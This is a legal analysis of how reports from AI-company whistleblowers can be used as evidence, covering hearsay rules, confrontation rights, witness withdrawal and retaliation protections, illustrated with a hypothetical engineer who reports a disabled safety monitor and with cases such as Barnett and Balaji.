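California is suing OpenAI in state court, where the California Evidence Code applies. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1222* gives the main rule on employees' statements, which is that the company must have authorised the person to make statements about the subject on its behalf. An ordinary engineer's remark about her work may fail this test, though it would easily qualify under the federal rule.

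In *Bowser v. Ford Motor Company* (2022), for example, a dispute over a diesel engine in a pickup truck, the buyers used years of internal emails to show that Ford knew about the engine's faults. Counsel Stack's *Bowser v. Ford Motor Company* reproduces many of them. In one, a director called the monthly cost of replacing fuel injectors under warranty "absolutely disgraceful". In another, a warranty manager worried that a subpoena might expose test results and recommended deleting the emails. The jury found for the buyers and awarded about $254,000 in punitive damages.

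Ford argued on appeal that section 1222 did not cover messages between its own staff. The court disagreed and upheld the use of most of the documents. The law firm Severson & Werson explains that a senior title can be enough to show authority, but that for a lower-level employee there must be other evidence of authority over the particular subject.

Three emails failed that test, according to Simons and colleagues. In one, a purchasing manager wrote that the engine's launch was not going well. Another listed major warranty problems. In the third, Scott Eeley, a quality specialist, complained that a director had pressed him to "confess the product was crap". Of the three, his email looks most like a whistleblower's report, and the court held that the jury should not have seen it.

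The mistake did not change the verdict. Jurors had also watched Eeley describe the same pressure in a deposition from an earlier case, and the court held that the trial judge had properly admitted that testimony under a separate exception.

An engineer in California would therefore benefit from a document, such as an on-call procedure, that makes her responsible for reporting monitoring failures. Without one, the state could try to have her message admitted as a business record, or offer it only to prove that she gave a warning. The executives' replies to the two OpenAI employees should be easier to admit than the employees' emails, because the executives' titles suggest they had authority to speak for the company.

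Unlike the federal rules, California's also have no general residual exception, and their official-records rule covers acts, conditions and events but has no clause for the findings of an investigation. Another section of California's code can admit an employee's statement when the employer's liability depends on that employee's own breach of duty. The California Courts of Appeal (1970) used it to admit an employee's statement to police after an accident, but the section's scope is disputed. It would rarely help admit a report from an engineer who noticed that a colleague had switched off the monitor, though it might help admit that colleague's confession.

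### The engineer's three accounts

Suppose the engineer does not testify but has already given the same account three times. She sent an internal message during the test, filed a report with Cal OES while she still had her job, and spoke to an investigator for the Attorney General a month after her dismissal.

Her internal message is probably the strongest. She wrote it as an employee, about her own work, before she had a dispute with the company. If she sent it while looking at the dashboard, a federal court could also admit it under an exception for descriptions of an event made as it happens. If a manager read it, it also proves that the company was warned.

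Her report to Cal OES may contain more detail, and it has a reasonable chance of being admitted under the federal rule. That depends on whether monitoring was part of her job. The rule does not require her to have been speaking to a colleague or acting in the company's interest. The company would argue that she had become its opponent and that informing the state was not part of her job. California's rule requires authority to speak for the company, which she probably lacked. The report also can't show that executives knew about the problem unless someone told them about it.

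The interview is the weakest evidence, even though it may be the fullest account. She no longer works for the company, so the employee rule does not apply. The investigator's notes add another layer of hearsay, and his official duty to write them doesn't make him a witness to the test. If she signed the interview under oath, it would be more credible, but the affidavit would still be hearsay because the company had no chance to question her.

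The engineer's dismissal also gives her a new motive to blame the company. A California Law Revision Commission memo describes one critic's worry that an employee dismissed for his accident record "has nothing to lose" by blaming his former employer. The engineer's anger is justified if her dismissal was retaliation, but a judge still has to consider whether that anger biased her account.

| Account | Proof that the company had a warning | Proof that monitoring was off, federal civil case | Proof that monitoring was off, Californian civil case | Criminal trial |
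|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal message during the test | Yes, if a responsible person read it | Probably admissible against the company | Only if she had authority over the subject, or if it was a routine record | Probably admissible against the company |
| Report to Cal OES while employed | Only if the company learned of it | Arguable | Probably inadmissible | Doubtful, depending on its main purpose |
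| Interview after dismissal | No, because it came too late | Probably inadmissible, unless Rule 807 applies | Probably inadmissible | Inadmissible in most cases |

An investigator who interviews a dismissed reporter should therefore ask what she wrote while still employed, and to whom. The interview can still lead him to those messages. If he thinks she may become unavailable, he can also arrange for her to give sworn testimony at which the company may question her. Such testimony falls under a different exception.

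### Criminal trials

A criminal defendant has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. It can exclude a statement that satisfies every hearsay exception.

In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), Michael Crawford claimed self-defence when tried for stabbing a man who he said had tried to rape his wife, Sylvia. She did not testify because state law let Crawford block her testimony, so prosecutors played the jury her recorded statement to police. Washington's highest court thought the recording reliable because it matched Crawford's own statement. The Supreme Court disagreed. According to the syllabus from the West Virginia Judiciary (2024), the statements matched partly because both were unclear about whether the victim had drawn a weapon.

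The Court held that prosecutors may not use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement, even if a judge believes it is reliable, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine her. The Court did not fully define "testimonial", but the edited opinion from Indiana University contrasts a formal statement to government officers with a casual remark to an acquaintance.

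The engineer's interview with the Attorney General's investigator would almost certainly be testimonial in a prosecution. Her internal message probably would not be, because she wrote it to get a safeguard working again. Her report to Cal OES is harder to classify. In *Davis v. Washington* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed statements from an emergency call whose main purpose was to get help with a continuing danger. Her report resembles that call if it says that agents are loose now, but looks more like evidence for a later case if it describes last Tuesday's test.

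This right currently has a limited role in AI safety because SB 53's penalties and California's suit against OpenAI are both civil. It would become important if prosecutors charged executives with fraud, or with destroying records to obstruct an investigation.

### Agencies and legislatures

Administrative judges can usually admit hearsay. In a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation case before the Labor Department, formal rules of evidence do not apply, although the judge should still seek the most probative evidence. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court held that written medical reports could support the denial of disability benefits even though the doctors did not testify. The claimant could have subpoenaed the doctors but did not.

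California's general rules for administrative hearings are stricter. An agency may use hearsay to explain or supplement other evidence, but if the other side objects in time, hearsay alone cannot support a finding unless a civil court would admit it. Under these rules, an agency could use the engineer's interview to explain an alert log, but not as a substitute for one.

Legislators have the most freedom to use a report without its author's testimony. A congressional committee can read a letter aloud, publish an unsworn account or question a company about a newspaper story, as House Democrats did with the OpenAI employees' warnings. It can also use an anonymous account to decide whom to call to testify. But a committee cannot impose a civil penalty, and a court will not admit a statement merely because a committee published it. Some federal judges have refused to treat congressional reports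 as official findings because they thought the reports were too political.

### England and the European Union

English civil courts no longer exclude evidence because it is hearsay. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, the party using it should give notice, and the judge decides how much weight it deserves. The judge can consider whether it would have been reasonable to call the author, how soon after the event she made the statement, and whether she had a motive to misrepresent anything. The judge would probably rank the engineer's three accounts in the same order, but all of them could be in evidence.

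English criminal courts can admit a statement from a witness who is absent for specific reasons, such as death, illness or fear. The court must know who the witness is, so an anonymous report does not qualify under that rule.

Most EU countries have no general hearsay ban, and judges evaluate the evidence freely. The EU's own courts take a similar approach when they review European Commission decisions. In *Dalmine v Commission* (2007), a case about a steel-tube cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to disregard a document just because its source was anonymous. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so that precedent would probably help it use a document from an anonymous insider, if it could show the document was reliable.

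Criminal defendants in Britain and the EU also have a right to examine witnesses under the European Convention on Human Rights, but it is less absolute than the American right. In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a doctor convicted of indecently assaulting two patients. One had died before the trial, so the jury heard her statement to the police instead. The court found no violation, partly because she had promptly told two friends about the assault and because the other patient described a very similar one. The court did find a violation for the second applicant, who had been convicted of a stabbing. The only witness who claimed to have seen him do it was too frightened to testify, and nothing else adequately tested that account.

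### Is it fair to use an accusation nobody can question?

A company can have a legitimate reason to object when its accuser does not testify. An honest engineer can misread a dashboard, and cross-examination might quickly expose the mistake. Without cross-examination, a jury could decide that a named manager had endangered the public, and he might lose his career over an error the engineer would have corrected if asked.

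The danger is greater if the accuser stands to gain from the accusation. In 1603 an English court tried Sir Walter Raleigh for treason, largely on the written accusations of his alleged accomplice, Lord Cobham. Raleigh argued that Cobham had lied to save himself and demanded that the judges call Cobham to testify. They refused, and the jury convicted Raleigh. The Supreme Court cited this trial in *Crawford* to explain what the confrontation right is meant to prevent. A reporter who wants an award, a settlement or revenge also has a motive to lie, though a weaker one than Cobham's, even if most reporters have no such motive.

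Untested accusations can also hurt engineers. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive at a defence contractor, lost his job in the 1950s after the government revoked his security clearance, relying on informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither the President nor Congress had authorised that procedure. If courts accepted anonymous accusations freely, AI companies could use them against researchers too. The three OpenAI dismissed have complained that they never learned exactly what they were accused of disclosing.

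The main reply is that other evidence can test an absent person's account. If the engineer wrote that monitoring stopped at 2:14 p.m., and a separate cloud provider's log records the same time, her absence matters little on that point. Developers can also rebut a false report more easily than most parties can, because they have the logs, the code and access to the reporter's colleagues. Excluding every untested account would also let the more powerful side benefit when a witness is too frightened to appear, although a separate rule covers parties that deliberately keep a witness away.

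Corroboration answers the objection only for the facts it confirms. A log that records the time of the shutdown may not show whether the manager ordered it. Similarly, Sylvia Crawford's recording matched her husband's statement but did not settle the most important fact. People tend to believe the rest of an account once part of it proves accurate, so an accuser with a grudge could make a false claim about the manager more believable by attaching it to a true one about the monitor.

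The American civil rules seem defensible when the author wrote as an employee and the company can answer from its own records. They are too generous if a court treats a rumour in an internal channel as proof of a manager's intentions. To prove those, investigators should find a message the manager wrote or someone who heard him speak. In a criminal case, the stronger American right to confront witnesses is worth the loss of some truthful evidence because the defendant may go to prison.

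### Admissible evidence can still be weak

Admitting a report only means that the judge or jury may consider it. When Congress was debating the federal hearsay rules in the 1970s, a Senate committee noted that an admissible statement might still be too weak, if it were the only evidence, for the case to reach a jury.

An author who doesn't testify also can't defend herself in court. If the court admits her statement to prove that what it says is true, Rule 806 generally lets the company attack her credibility as if she had testified. The company can show that she exaggerated an earlier incident or told a friend something different, even if she never had a chance to explain.

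Jurors may also wonder why she isn't there. They might blame the company, suspect that she no longer believes her own report, or find a live witness more convincing than a printed message. A technician can help by explaining the alert log in court, including what the dashboard showed at 2:14 p.m. and why an engineer looking at it would have concluded that nobody was monitoring the test.

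## What if the reporter retracts, settles or dies?

An official investigation can usually continue after the reporter withdraws, changes her story or dies, because the case belongs to the agency. A private lawsuit normally ends when the person who brought it settles. The reporter's earlier account is most likely to stay usable if the company has already had a chance to question her about it under oath.

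### Who controls the case

In a penalty case under SB 53, the engineer would be a witness, not a party, so the Attorney General could continue the case and subpoena her even if she wrote to say she was withdrawing. Other proceedings depend more on her, but she could end few of them on her own.

| Proceeding | Can the reporter end it alone? |
|---|---|
| SEC investigation that began with her tip | No. The SEC can continue without her consent |
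| Discrimination charge at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | No. The EEOC must consent to a withdrawal |
| Retaliation complaint at the Labor Department | No. The department must approve a withdrawal or settlement |
| False Claims Act suit | No. The judge and the U.S. Attorney General must consent in writing |
| Private retaliation suit | Yes at an early stage; later she normally needs the company's agreement or the judge's |

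If a tipster wants an award, the SEC can ask her for explanations, documents and testimony. She may lose the award if she withdraws, but she can't stop the investigation.

In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court called the EEOC the master of its own case. The agency could sue to recover money for Eric Baker, a grill operator, even though he had agreed to arbitrate any dispute, because the agency itself had not. The Court added that a settlement between Baker and the company would have limited how much the EEOC could recover for him. In 2017, an appeals court let the EEOC keep investigating Union Pacific after the two employees who had complained lost their own lawsuit.

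Before approving a settlement, OSHA, or a judge at a later stage, mainly checks whether its terms are fair and in the public interest. The Labor Department seldom pursues an employee's claim without her. But OSHA sends copies of aviation complaints to the FAA and of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints to the SEC, and those agencies can act on the underlying report whatever happens to her retaliation complaint.

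The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep a share of what the government recovers. An engineer could use it if a developer sold a model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had monitored the model as the contract required. Settling the case requires official consent, which makes it harder for the developer to buy her off at the government's expense. The requirement is weaker in the federal circuit that includes California, where the government can object to a settlement but its approval isn't needed once it has declined to take over the case.

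If the engineer settles her own suit over her firing, the company no longer has to give her lawyers documents or defend itself at a public trial. The settlement doesn't bind the Attorney General, but he may never learn what her lawyers would have found. If she dies, her claim usually passes to her estate. In federal court, someone must ask to take her place within 90 days of a formal notice of the death, or the judge will dismiss the claim.

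### When the reporter takes it back

Suppose that after her dismissal, the engineer told the Attorney General's investigator that monitoring was off. At a federal trial a year later, she testifies that it was on and that she had misread the dashboard. Before December 2026, jurors could normally have used the interview only as a reason to doubt her testimony, and the judge would have told them not to treat it as proof that monitoring was off. Evidence Rule 801(d)(1)(A) made an exception only for an earlier statement given under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing, deposition or other formal proceeding.

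An amendment removed that condition on 1 December 2026. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted the amendment in April and set the date. Congress could have blocked it by passing a law, under the statute reproduced by U.S. Courts, but does not appear to have done so. An earlier statement is now exempt from the hearsay ban if the person who made it testifies, the other side can cross-examine her about it, and it is inconsistent with her testimony. The amendment applies to cases that begin after 1 December and, "insofar as just and practicable", to those already under way.

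Furman's committee reasoned that the usual dangers of hearsay largely disappear when the person who made the statement is in court, because jurors can watch her deny it or explain why she changed her mind. The committee also wanted to get rid of a confusing instruction to jurors. The oath requirement had mostly helped prosecutors, whose witnesses testify to a grand jury and then say something different at trial.

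Colin Miller, a law professor, objected that a court could convict a defendant solely on a statement the witness no longer stands by, but the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers strongly supported the change. The committee stressed in its note that the rule decides only whether jurors may hear the statement, not whether it is enough to prove a case. Miller's worry is still reasonable when nothing else supports the first account. If an engineer has said both that monitoring was on and that it was off, jurors have little reason to prefer either version until someone produces the alert log.

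The amendment can also help the company. If the engineer signs a retraction to get a settlement and later testifies that monitoring was off after all, the company can now offer the retraction as proof that monitoring was on. Under the old rule, the company could normally have used an unsworn retraction only to attack her credibility. The change gives reporters another reason not to sign a retraction they don't believe.

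The change makes little difference in California's courts. The state's evidence code has long allowed a witness's earlier inconsistent statements as evidence even if they weren't made under oath, as long as the witness has a chance to explain them. Judges can also treat a false claim not to remember as inconsistent with what the witness said before.

Some retractions are true. If the engineer now says she was looking at the dashboard for a different test, investigators can check that against the log. A retraction that says only that her report was "inaccurate" deserves less weight, especially if the company's lawyers wrote it. Some retractions are also involuntary. For example, an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams to retract her criticism of Meta.

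### How to preserve testimony

The amended rule doesn't help if the engineer never testifies at the trial. Rule 804(b)(1) covers testimony that a witness gave earlier at a trial, hearing or lawful deposition and can no longer repeat, for example because she has died. The party now facing the testimony must have had an opportunity, and a similar motive, to question her. In a civil case, it can be enough that a predecessor with the same interest had that opportunity.

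A deposition is questioning under oath outside court, usually with lawyers for both sides and often on video. Under Civil Rule 32, a party can use a deposition taken in the same case as evidence at trial if the witness has died, is too ill to attend or is more than 100 miles from the courthouse, unless that party arranged her absence. If the company's lawyer attended the deposition but asked nothing, the company still had its opportunity to question the witness.

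Using a deposition from a different case is harder. Suppose the company deposes the engineer in her retaliation suit and asks mostly about her performance reviews. She then dies, and the Attorney General wants to use her answers to prove that monitoring was off. The company can argue that it had no reason in the first case to ask which dashboard she had looked at. In *Berroteran v. Superior Court* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that an ordinary pre-trial deposition from an earlier case is generally inadmissible under the state's version of the rule, because the party it is later used against often had little reason to question the witness fully. The side offering the deposition can try to show that it is an exception.

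Her lawyers can reduce the risk by questioning her fully at her deposition. Lawyers often ask their own client few questions there because they expect her to testify at trial. If she is ill, frightened or likely to settle, they should have her describe the whole test on video, identify her messages and explain how she knew what she knew. They should also say on the record that they intend to use the deposition at trial, which makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know it should cross-examine her thoroughly.

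A sworn interview with the Attorney General's staff can be a good guide to what to ask at a deposition, but it can't replace one.

Civil Rule 27 lets someone preserve testimony before a lawsuit exists. The person asks a federal court for permission and has to show:

1. She expects to be a party to a federal case but cannot yet bring it.
2. What the case would be about, and her interest in it.
3. Which facts she wants to establish, and why she needs to preserve the testimony now.
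4. Who the opposing parties are likely to be.
5. Who the witness is and what the witness will probably say.

The expected opponents normally get at least 21 days' notice of the hearing. The judge can then order a deposition if it may prevent a failure or delay of justice. An employee with a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint might fit this rule, because she has to give the Labor Department 180 days before she can take the case to federal court. If she became seriously ill in the second month, she could ask to testify at once. The rule is not meant for finding out whether there is a case, and someone who can already sue usually has to do so before seeking a deposition.

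A witness may also have moved away. WilmerHale's *Tim Cook And Gillian Farrell Outline What A Proposed Rule 45 Amendment* (2026) describes a proposal to let federal trial courts compel distant witnesses to testify by video. If adopted, the change would take effect in December 2027, and judges would still need compelling reasons to allow remote testimony. An engineer who had left California for a job in Boston could then answer questions live, so neither side would have to rely on an old recording.

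### John Barnett's unfinished deposition

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. He told supervisors about metal shavings near flight-control wiring and about faults in up to a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Whistleblower’s Family Settles Suit With Aircraft Maker Over His Death* (2025). He left in 2017 and filed a retaliation complaint under the aviation whistleblower law.

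His lawyer, Robert Turkewitz, told WBUR (2024) that OSHA investigated for up to four years before the case went to an administrative law judge. The case was in its seventh year when it got a trial date of late June 2024.

Boeing's lawyers questioned Barnett all day on Thursday 7 March 2024, and then his own lawyers questioned him. He put off his trip home to Louisiana to finish testifying on Saturday, Fortune (2025) reported. He did not arrive for the last session. The county coroner ruled his death a suicide, according to Michigan Public (2025).

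John Barnett gave two days of sworn testimony before he died, including his account of how Boeing had allegedly broken its own procedures and FAA rules. That testimony remained available, as did his written complaints and any records Boeing had kept. Investigators could also check some of his claims without him. An FAA review in 2017 had already found that the factory where he had worked had lost track of at least 53 faulty parts.

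The last session never took place, and Barnett couldn't answer Boeing's witnesses at the trial. Nobody could ask him about a document that turned up later. Federal investigators were examining Boeing at the time because a panel had blown out of a 737 Max in January. He had worked on a different aircraft at a different factory, so he couldn't have explained that failure, but he might have helped them compare how the two sites treated inspectors.

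The judge could probably have used the two days of testimony, since formal rules of evidence do not apply in these Labor Department hearings. Boeing might have objected that the questioning was incomplete, but that objection would have been fairly weak because Boeing had already questioned him for a full day.

His retaliation case continued after he died, although it had lost its main witness. In March 2025 his family also sued Boeing over his death, and the company denied responsibility. Boeing agreed to pay at least $50,000, and the two sides reached a confidential settlement that dismissed all the claims, including the retaliation case, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Settles Whistleblower Suit Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025). So no judge decided whether Boeing had retaliated against him.

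Much of the damage came from delay. If Barnett had given his deposition in the first or second year, his lawyers could have recorded his full testimony while his memories of the factory were fresh.

### Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left OpenAI in August 2024, does not appear to have given sworn testimony before he died. That October he told The New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law by training models on protected material, and published an essay making the argument. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI, and on 18 November its lawyers named him in a court filing as one of several people likely to have relevant documents.

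Police found him dead in his San Francisco apartment eight days later. He was 26. The city's chief medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and police found no evidence of foul play. His parents dispute the finding, and have commissioned a private autopsy and asked for a further investigation.

The copyright case continued because the plaintiff is the newspaper, which can demand OpenAI's training records and question the people who built the datasets. Balaji's essay is a poor substitute for his testimony. He wrote it after leaving the company, so the federal rule on employees' statements would not cover it, and most of it is legal argument. His testimony might have been more useful for explaining who chose the data and what colleagues said about it.

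### What a public hearing preserves

The New York City Council questioned AI companies and former employees on 5 October 2026. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* has a searchable transcript of the hearing, which lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, testified in person. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified remotely, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

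A transcript like this records each speaker's words and the date. If Coxon later denied having said that nobody knows how to control any AI system, anyone could check the transcript. If he contradicted that statement as a witness in a federal trial, the amended rule on inconsistent statements would let jurors treat the earlier statement as evidence.

When used against a company, however, the former employees' testimony has the same weakness as the engineer's interview. Councilmembers could ask them questions, but the companies' lawyers could not cross-examine them. If Kokotajlo became unavailable, OpenAI could object that it never had a chance to cross-examine him, even if he had testified under oath. dpa-AFX (2026) reports that the companies' representatives testified under oath, but press accounts do not specify whether the former employees did.

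Much of what the former employees said was also opinion or prediction. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reported that Coxon thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. That prediction may matter a great deal to legislators deciding whether to regulate, but it would not help a jury decide who switched off a monitor. Kokotajlo left OpenAI two years before the Hugging Face breach, so he could not have seen it from inside.

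The companies' answers may be the most useful evidence from the hearing. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, to speak for it, so a court could probably admit her statements against the company even under California's narrower rule on employees' statements. But many of the companies' answers were indirect, and the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, complained that none of the four representatives could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. At a deposition, a lawyer can repeat a question until the witness answers it or a judge steps in.

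SpaceXAI did not attend the NYC Council hearing despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin also invited employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Talking confidentially with council staff could protect an employee's job, but if the employee later disappeared, investigators could use what she had said only as a lead.

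### When the company caused the silence

A company that silences a witness can lose the right to complain that it never questioned her. Lawyers call this forfeiture by wrongdoing. Under federal Rule 804(b)(6), the side that wants to use her earlier statement has to show that:

1. she is unavailable as a witness
2. the other side did something wrongful, or went along with it
3. this caused her absence
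4. the other side intended to keep her from testifying

The wrongful act does not have to be a crime, and the standard of proof is only "more likely than not". If all four conditions hold, the company can no longer use the hearsay ban to exclude her statement, even if nobody cross-examined her about it.

Intent is usually the hardest element to prove. In *Giles v. California* (2008), Dwayne Giles had shot his former girlfriend, Brenda Avie, and claimed self-defence. Prosecutors told jurors that, about three weeks before the shooting, she had reported to police that he had attacked and threatened her. California's courts allowed this evidence because Giles had caused her absence by killing her. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a defendant who causes a witness's absence loses his constitutional right to confront her only if he meant to stop her from testifying. The Court added that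 a history of abuse could help prove that intent, because abusers often try to keep victims from seeking help.

*Giles* concerned criminal trials, but the federal evidence rule requires the same intent in civil cases, and so does California's. Under the California rule, a judge also can't find forfeiture based on the absent witness's statement alone. If the engineer wrote, "They told me to leave the country before the trial," the state would need other evidence, such as the manager's message or a plane ticket the company bought.

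Ordinary workplace pressure will often not be enough. Suppose managers exclude the engineer from meetings, give her a poor review and then dismiss her, and she becomes so discouraged that she stops answering the Attorney General's calls. This may be unlawful retaliation, but she is probably still available as a witness, because the Attorney General can subpoena her. The managers may also have wanted to punish her for the report, or to get rid of someone they disliked, without thinking about a trial.

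The case would be stronger if a manager wrote, "She can't be around when the state starts taking depositions," and the company then moved her to an office abroad, beyond the reach of a subpoena. Some federal appeals courts have held that preventing testimony need not be the only purpose. A threat made the day after a subpoena arrives would be much stronger evidence of that purpose than a dismissal made before anyone expected an investigation.

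Barnett's case shows how demanding the rule is. His family blamed Boeing's treatment of him for his death, but proving that would not have shown that Boeing meant to stop him from testifying. Boeing's own lawyers were in the middle of taking his testimony when he died. No one asked a court to decide the point.

The intent requirement leaves a gap, because a company can benefit from a witness's collapse if it caused the collapse through cruelty or carelessness, without meaning to stop her from testifying. Without the requirement, though, a judge would have to decide whether the company had mistreated her before deciding whether jurors could hear her account of the mistreatment. It seems better to preserve her testimony early and compensate her or her family for the mistreatment than to broaden the forfeiture rule.

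### Prosecutions without the complainant

No one appears to have studied how AI safety cases fare after the reporter withdraws. The closest large body of evidence comes from domestic violence cases, where victims often stop cooperating and some prosecutors continue without them.

Smith, Davis and colleagues (2001) studied American prosecutors who had adopted "no-drop" policies, under which the victim's wishes do not decide whether a case continues. The share of cases dismissed fell from about 79% to 29% in Everett, Washington, and from about 47% to 14% in Klamath Falls, Oregon. Prosecutors relied on emergency calls, photographs and police officers' observations, and their success depended heavily on whether judges would admit such evidence.

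The results were worse in Milwaukee, where the district attorney began in the mid-1990s to accept cases even if the victim did not come to a meeting about the charges. Davis, Smith and Taylor (2003) found that the share of arrests leading to prosecution rose from 20% to 60%, but cases took twice as long, the conviction rate fell, and victims were less satisfied. The court did not have enough staff for the extra cases, so the backlog, rather than the victims' absence, probably caused some of the harm.

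Victims' cooperation still mattered a great deal where prosecutors could choose whether to prosecute. Dawson and Dinovitzer (2001) found that, in a specialised court in Toronto, the odds of prosecution were about seven times higher when prosecutors thought the victim was cooperative. Victims were more likely to cooperate if they had recorded a video statement or met staff who supported witnesses. The video may not have caused the cooperation, since victims who agreed to record one may have been more willing from the start.

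These figures show that authorities can finish many cases without the complainant if they gather other evidence early. They don't measure what share of AI cases would survive. Police at a home can photograph an injury and write down what they see within minutes, while the Attorney General may hear about a disabled monitor months later and then have to ask the company for the log. All three studies also predate the 2004 *Crawford* decision, so American prosecutors may now find it harder to proceed without the victim.

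Some differences favour AI cases. Most of the studied prosecutions were criminal, while California's suit against OpenAI is civil, with a lower standard of proof and no constitutional right to confront witnesses. An AI company may also hold thousands of records of a single test, whereas domestic violence often has no witness except the victim. The engineer's withdrawal would harm the case most in the first few weeks, before she had told anyone which test to look at and while the company was still deleting its logs on schedule.

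## How can a reporter be protected from pressure to withdraw?

A reporter under pressure needs help before her case ends, such as a court order that reinstates her before she runs out of money. California law makes such orders available to AI safety staff. Federal law is weaker and does little for an employee who could lose her visa or unvested shares.

### What might make her give up

Suppose the engineer has reported the disabled monitor and expects to testify in a year. The table lists the main pressures on her in the meantime.

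| Pressure | Law in force | Company policy or outside help | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | Temporary reinstatement in California | Grants from support groups | Similar orders under S.1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill |
| Lost equity | Damages, though courts disagree about unvested shares | OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel vested equity | Count equity in double back pay |
| Lost visa | A short period to find a new sponsor | Immigration lawyers | Permission to stay and work while a complaint is open |
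| Legal costs | Company may have to pay if she wins | Free lawyers, grants | Explicit recovery of costs under S.1792 |
| Countersuit | Early dismissal of some suits over protected speech in California | Free lawyers | Ban on threats to enforce secrecy agreements |
| Phone search | Californian limits, with an exception for misconduct inquiries | Digital security advice | – |
| Blacklisting | California bans lying to a former employee's prospective employer | – | Express ban in S.1792 |
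| Isolation | Judge can consider the effect on colleagues | Follow-up calls, peer support | – |

Visas are probably the hardest problem. An engineer on an H-1B, a common work visa, normally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. Gitau and colleagues propose treating withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and letting affected workers stay for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. The engineer would need documents showing her report and what her employer did next, but she would not have to win her case first. Some people facing dismissal might file weak complaints to gain time, a risk with any protection that starts early enough to help.

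Employees also can't easily refuse a phone search. California generally bars employers from asking for employees' personal messages, but allows it if the employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. A leak inquiry like the one at OpenAI may well qualify. An employee can ask to call a lawyer before unlocking her phone, though the company might treat the delay as a refusal.

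A company can also pressure the reporter's partner. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, since both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI. Section 1102.5 partly fills this gap by barring employers from retaliating against an employee because a relative made a report that the section protects.

### Getting the job back before trial

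A judge normally orders a company to do something before trial only if the employee is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Lost wages rarely meet that test. In 2017 California made these orders easier to get in retaliation cases, as Goodwin's *CA Employer Retaliation Law Altered* (2017) explains. A judge can now order temporary reinstatement if there is "reasonable cause" to believe that the employer broke the law. The state's Labor Commissioner can ask for the order during an investigation, and an employee with a section 1102.5 claim can ask for it herself.

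SB 53 lets covered employees ask a court for the same kind of order. According to FindLaw's text, the judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. But the developer can dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to her claim. If the three OpenAI researchers asked for such orders, the company would presumably cite its allegations about sensitive information, and the judge would have to form an early view of which explanation was more plausible.

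No employee appears to have publicly tested the SB 53 procedure yet. A company might also reinstate an engineer and pay her but keep her away from its systems. Her pay would ease the pressure to settle, but she couldn't check the dashboard she will have to describe in court.

Federal reinstatement orders have proved hard to enforce. In October 2022, OSHA ordered Exxon Mobil to immediately rehire two computational scientists, Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, who had complained under Sarbanes-Oxley that the company dismissed them over concerns leaked to the media. Exxon did not take them back, so they went to court. According to Epstein Becker Green's *New Jersey Federal District Court Judge Concludes It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, the judge held in 2023, as several other district courts had, that courts can enforce only final orders.

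The appeal did not settle that question, because the scientists had by then dropped the agency case to pursue a separate lawsuit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2024) held that the reinstatement order had ended with the agency case. An employee who leaves a slow agency process for a federal court should therefore expect to lose any interim order from the agency. S.1792 uses the aviation whistleblower law's procedures, which also include interim reinstatement, so enforcement of its interim orders may be uncertain too. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy California's reasonable-cause orders instead.

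### California's 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, Californian law has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) puts this presumption in section 98.6 of the Labor Code and in the equal-pay law, not in section 1102.5. Gitau and colleagues therefore overstate its scope when they describe any adverse action in that period as unlawful by default.

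Section 98.6 covers conduct described in Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the code, which includes section 1102.5, but SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a new Chapter 5.1, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* shows. An engineer who reports that her company broke SB 53 can probably use the presumption anyway, because section 1102.5 covers reports of state-law violations. She probably can't use it if she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

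Suppose she reports a breach on 3 March. The presumption would apply if the company dismissed her on 20 May, but not on 10 June. However, if she gave the Attorney General a protected interview on 1 June, she could argue that the interview started a new 90-day period.

Crowell & Moring's *Amendments to California’s Retaliation Law Lighten the Burden for Employees* describes a three-step test in which the presumption helps the employee make her initial case, and the employer can then rebut it with a legitimate reason. Even without the presumption, timing would often have got her past the first step. The presumption may be more useful in negotiations, because the company's lawyers know from the start that the company will have to explain its actions.

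### Names, lawyers and managers

If the engineer testifies, the company will normally learn her name, but a judge can limit who sees it. A protective order can restrict a document to the lawyers, or to named people at the company who need it to prepare a defence. Public filings can call her Jane Doe. In *Does I thru XXIII v. Advanced Textile* (2000), a federal appeals court let 23 garment workers on the Pacific island of Saipan sue under pseudonyms because they feared dismissal, deportation and worse. The court weighed how severe the threatened harm was and how reasonable the workers' fear was against fairness to the employers and the public's interest in open courts.

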